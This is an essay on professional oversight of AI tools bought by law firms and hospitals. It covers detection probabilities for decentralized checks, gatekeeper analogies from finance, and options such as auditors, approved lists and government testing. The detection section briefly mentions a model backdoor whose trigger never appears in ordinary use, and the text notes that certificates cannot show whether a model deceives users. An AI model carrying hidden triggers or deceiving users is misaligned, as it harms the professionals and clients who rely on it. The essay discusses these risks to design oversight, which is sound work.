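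Zittrain summarises several roles that Kraakman distinguished. A bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test. A chaperone monitors and influences a client through a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A solo lawyer could act as a bouncer by refusing any tool without a named base model. Acting as a chaperone requires staff that only large hospitals and firms have.

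### What hospitals already do

Some hospitals have overseen the medical AI they use for years. Price (2022), in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, argues that they have to, because many medical AI systems never go through FDA review and a national review could not show how a tool will work at a particular hospital. In one of his examples, software for detecting pneumonia on X-rays failed at another hospital because it had relied on clues about how staff took the images. In another, a widely used sepsis predictor performed poorly, perhaps because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

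According to Price, Duke's health system put each new model through several stages of review. Clinical leaders first defined what the model should improve and by how much. Staff tested it on old records and then on current ones. If it did well enough, they ran it in the background of the record system, where a few testers could see its output but did not use it to treat anyone. The model then had to pass a further study before doctors could use it in routine care. The University of Michigan ran models in the background for at least six months before a committee decided whether to adopt them.

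This is strong evidence that buyers can oversee performance, but weaker evidence that they can oversee lineage, since none of these steps requires anyone to know how a model was trained. The evidence also comes from wealthy academic hospitals. Price calls leaving every site to create its own system "a recipe for failure" because resources vary so much. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances.

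Leaving oversight to individual doctors would not solve the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's account of oversight by national bodies, hospitals and clinicians, and notes that current FDA guidance leaves much of this work to clinicians. Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) cites a growing body of research showing that clinicians are poorly prepared for it.

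### How much 200 buyers would catch

Decentralized oversight is appealing because many weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose Redmargin has a hidden defect, and each firm that uses it has a 2% chance of catching the defect in a given year. If *n* firms check independently, the chance that at least one catches it that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 98% for 200 firms.

"Independently" means that one firm's failure to find the defect doesn't make another firm's failure more likely. If all 200 firms rely on the same statement from the vendor, there is effectively only one check, and the chance stays at 2%.

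| Firms using the tool | How they check | Chance that the other firms hear of the defect within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | All independently, and every finder reports it | 98% |
| 50 | All independently, and every finder reports it | 64% |
| 200 | All independently, but a finder reports it only one time in ten | 33% |
| 200 | Ten independently, the rest copying them, and every finder reports it | 18% |
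| 200 | All relying on one vendor statement, and any finder reports it | 2% |

Fifty firms that check independently and report what they find provide better oversight than 200 that mostly don't report. With 200 independent firms, about four would find the defect in an average year. If those four stopped using Redmargin without telling anyone, the other 196 would keep using it.

In practice, firms' checks are only partly independent. Firms that use the same tool read different contracts, but they may all miss the same kinds of defects. Suppose half of all defects are ones no customer can detect, such as a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary work, and each firm has a 4% chance of catching any other defect. The average chance per firm is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 200 firms catches a randomly chosen defect is just under 50%, and adding firms can't raise it above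 that. Catching the other half would require a different kind of check, perhaps one with access to the model's weights.

Gatekeepers can also affect one another's behaviour. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law article on business transactions with several gatekeepers, treats each one's power to deter fraud as dependent on the others and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. In Redmargin's case, a small firm might reasonably assume that the vendor's largest customer had examined the product, while that customer assumed the cloud host had. Each would then check less than if it were the only gatekeeper.

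Pooling reports also helps with evidence that is too weak for any one firm to act on. The slant against Indian suppliers in the earlier hypothetical would take nearly 400 contracts of each kind to detect. Few small firms have that many, but 40 firms with ten of each could combine their results. However, more firms reporting also means more false alarms. If each of 200 firms had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a defect in a year, the chance of at least one false report would be 87%, so somebody would need the skill and money to investigate.

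### Auditors and credit-rating agencies

Finance has relied on private gatekeepers for much longer, with mixed results. According to *Beware of the Watchdog*, one common explanation of the Enron-era scandals and the 2008 financial crisis is that auditors, corporate lawyers and securities analysts failed to detect and stop misconduct. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Refusing to sign Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk.

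Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. The Government Accountability Office identified 92 announcements of corrected accounts in 1997 and 523 in the first nine months of 2005. The increase might mean that auditors had let more errors through, or that they had become stricter about having them corrected. Counts of reported AI failures would be just as hard to interpret.

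Lawyers and doctors have a better incentive than auditors in one respect, because they pay the AI vendor, whereas auditors are paid by the companies they examine. A law firm that rejects a bad tool loses only the time it hoped to save.

Investors' reliance on credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, is a less comforting comparison. Before 2008, thousands of banks and pension funds bought mortgage securities whose issuers had paid the agencies to rate them. Many of these buyers had professional staff and a legal duty to invest prudently, but many relied on the same few ratings instead of checking for themselves. Some regulations encouraged this reliance by restricting which securities an institution could hold based on their ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating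 in 2006 later lost it. Law firms and hospitals resemble these investors more than they resemble the agencies because they buy AI, and a bar rule that accepted a certificate as proof of due diligence could encourage the same reliance.

### Arguments for and against a duty

Supporters of a professional duty can point out that a lawyer or doctor who ignores a clear rule risks losing their licence, which is a stronger threat than most software buyers face. Licensing bodies already exist, so a state could add the duty without creating an agency. But those bodies would need to enforce it. HHS's audits found that few health providers were substantially meeting their duty under HIPAA to analyse risks.

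Professionals also see how tools behave in real work. A developer may never learn that its model handles Quebec leases badly or omits a patient's allergies when the patient speaks through an interpreter. This is the most persuasive argument for involving professionals, but it supports a duty to test tools and report failures more than a duty to trace a tool's origins.

The burden would fall more heavily on small firms. Walter points out that most American lawyers work in firms of five or fewer, while the guidance is written for firms with committees and security staff. He wants small firms to treat vendor checks as contract review, asking who sees the data and how long the vendor keeps it. Small firms could manage that, but those questions don't cover the base model. A duty could scale with size, as HIPAA's security measures do, so that a solo lawyer had to ask the vendor about the model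 while a hospital had to test it. It would still be wasteful for 200 small firms to spend five hours each asking one vendor the same questions when the vendor could publish its answers once.

When checking is voluntary, free-riding leads firms to do too little of it. Suppose a thorough test of Redmargin costs $2,000 and saves each of 200 firms $500 in expected losses, provided they hear the result. The test is worth $100,000 to the group, but a firm that pays for it alone loses $1,500, so each firm has reason to wait for another to pay. A professional duty forces every firm to contribute, but it may produce 200 cheap questionnaires when one good test would have been better. Sharing the cost of a test through a bar association would address the problem more directly.

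A rule can also lead people to collect documents they do not read. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, a critique of a New York City ethics opinion, calls for mandatory due diligence in AI procurement. This would include certifications under SOC 2, which covers a company's data controls, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. These certificates are easy to request and probably improve security, but they do not show whether a particular model deceives its users. If every firm accepted the same certificate, they would all be relying on one auditor's work.

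Limited choice is a harder objection to answer. A hospital cannot credibly threaten to switch if its record system supports only one note-writing tool, or if the alternatives run on the same model. Professionals have more choice among vendors than among leading developers, which is another reason to expect a duty to improve vendors first.

Investigation can also create liability. Zittrain recounts two cases about defamatory posts on early online services. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, believing that the company did not screen posts and had no reason to know of the defamation. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because it did screen posts, and accepted that the company might become more passive in response. Congress later replaced that rule. A law firm faces a similar temptation not to investigate an AI tool, because if it reads a worrying system card and buys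 the tool anyway, it creates evidence against itself. A duty to ask would remove the advantage of staying ignorant. It would also help to have a rule protecting firms that asked and acted reasonably on the answer.

Confidentiality restricts reporting but does not rule it out. Lawyers may not reveal information about a client's case, although the comments to Rule 1.6 let them discuss an issue as a hypothetical if nobody could identify the client. A report that Redmargin missed a liability cap in a schedule to a supply contract need not name the parties. Vendors' contracts may be a bigger obstacle if they treat test results as confidential, but a bar rule could forbid lawyers to accept such terms.

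Medicine has a partial model in a 2005 federal law that lets hospitals report errors in confidence to patient safety organizations, which analyse them. Aviation goes further, since pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. But in discussing a proposal for gatekeepers to report suspicions to regulators, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance warns that immunity could weaken existing duties, while a reporting duty without immunity might only add a burden. Protecting the report, but not the careless use of a tool, would reduce that conflict.

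### Other ways to check the models

Duties on developers have an advantage because the developer knows what it trained the model on and can test it once for everybody. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, and a lawyer could read the developer's summary instead of trying to reconstruct the model's lineage. But a developer cannot test every later version, and the EU's duties would probably not reach a small vendor, such as Redmargin's, that fine-tunes the model. A developer may also hide bad results, so its disclosures still need an independent check.

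Certified auditors could vet AI products on behalf of many users. An auditor with a 40% chance of finding a given defect would be about as likely to find it as 25 firms working independently with a 2% chance each. Sharing the work would also save money. If 200 hospitals each spent $300,000 vetting the same product, they would spend $60 million in total. If one team vetted it for $300,000 and each hospital spent $20,000 testing it on its own patients, the total would be $4.3 million. Cohen argues in the Harvard Gazette that part of every evaluation is common to many hospitals, and that repeating it without sharing the results is wasteful.

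Relying on one team would again leave only a single check. Paying three teams to do the common part separately would raise the total only to $4.9 million, and if each had an independent 40% chance of finding the defect, the chance that at least one would find it is 78%. The $20,000 figure for local tests is an assumption, but the saving remains large even if they cost several times as much.

AI auditors would need supervision too. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) finds that the outside firms companies hire to check their conduct are rarely sued, even after huge failures. The executives who hire them do not necessarily want strict checks. Hospitals or bar associations, rather than vendors, should therefore choose and pay AI auditors. The Biden administration supported a version of this for medicine, in which private "assurance labs" would test algorithms against agreed standards. According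 to Cohen, the Trump administration agrees there is a problem but has signalled that it dislikes this solution.

A list of approved tools would be the cheapest option for small practices. Walter proposes that bar associations keep one and update it regularly. As a condition of listing, the bar could require vendors to name the base model, submit test results and report changes, which would give a two-lawyer firm the bargaining power of a state bar. The bar would need to approve particular versions, since approval of "Redmargin" would mean little after the vendor replaced the model. A mistaken approval would affect every firm that relied on the list, so the bar would still need lawyers to report failures.

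The Joint Commission could do something similar for hospitals through accreditation, which they take seriously because they depend on it to bill Medicare and Medicaid. Cohen sees its voluntary guidance as a sign that it may be moving that way, but he expects that many hospital systems could not afford to follow the guidance if they took it seriously. To lower the cost, an accreditor could accept shared evaluations and ask each hospital only for a local test.

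A government can examine a model before its release and stop the release, which no buyer can do. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

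This gives the government far more leverage over developers than lawyers and doctors could have, but produces little that professionals can use. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November 2026, reports that officials would not disclose details. A hospital cannot rely on a test whose scope and results it does not know. Testing before release also misses any changes a vendor makes later. CAISI's published comparisons are more useful to buyers, though they cover few models and none of the finished products that lawyers and doctors use.

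### Proposals to extend the ethics rules

The most detailed recent proposal for lawyers is mainly about privacy. In *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data*, Cook (2026) recommends amending Model Rule 1.6 to require a risk assessment before and during any use of AI, with risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act. Using AI to correct grammar or summarise case law would carry little or no risk if it involved no personal data. Using it to draft a memo in a medical malpractice case would be a limited risk if the lawyer kept the client's sensitive details out of the tool, and the lawyer would have to tell the client about the AI.

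If the lawyer uploaded the client's medical records, the use could become high-risk. The lawyer would then have to share as little personal data as possible, make sure the tool did not train on that data, and get the client's informed consent. The lawyer would also investigate the vendor's privacy and security measures, sign a confidentiality agreement with the vendor, and record when and how they used AI.

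This would turn several advisory checks into a binding duty, and the records would help trace failures. But the tiers depend on the data that goes into a tool, with little regard for what the tool might do. Automating a workflow without personal data would be low-risk under Cook's scheme, even if a badly aligned agent could miss a filing deadline. The EU Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, but Cook does not ask lawyers to obtain that documentation.

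Cook answers two objections. The first is that the rules are deliberately vague so that they can adapt to new technology. She replies that the ABA amended them more than a decade ago for technologies that mattered less than AI. That shows an amendment is possible, though the committees' opinions since 2023 suggest that the old rules can also cover a lot without amendment. She calls the second objection, that new duties would slow innovation, speculative. She does not discuss the cost to small firms, where this objection is more concrete.

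The New York City Bar Association's committee on emerging companies and venture capital took a different approach in a policy paper published in August 2026. According to Clio's *Beyond the NYC Bar's AI Framework*, the committee would have lawyers decide whether to use AI on a document based on how standard and complex it is, how much tailoring it needs, how much negotiation they expect, and the firm's experience with that type of document. The committee rates nondisclosure agreements as highly suitable for AI and merger agreements as poorly suited. These ratings help lawyers see where to be careful, but they would be the same for every model, so they put no pressure on vendors or developers.

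The committee also wants a national framework within the Model Rules. Clio, which sells legal AI and has a stake in the outcome, objects that the United States has no national regulator of lawyers and no realistic path to one. Clio is right that no national body could enforce the framework, but states could still adopt a common text. Washington's supreme court, for example, added the ABA's 2012 comment on technology to the state's rules in 2016. A duty to ask about AI models could spread in the same way, though slowly and perhaps not to every state.

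Clio proposes that bar associations regulate record-keeping instead of the tools, as they already do for money that lawyers hold for clients. Lawyers would keep the prompts, intermediate outputs and final document, and note which templates or workflows they used. Clio's own product keeps such records, so the company stands to benefit. Lawyers could easily add the model's version if vendors disclosed it. A bar association that received 20 complaints about missed clauses could then check whether the same model was used each time.
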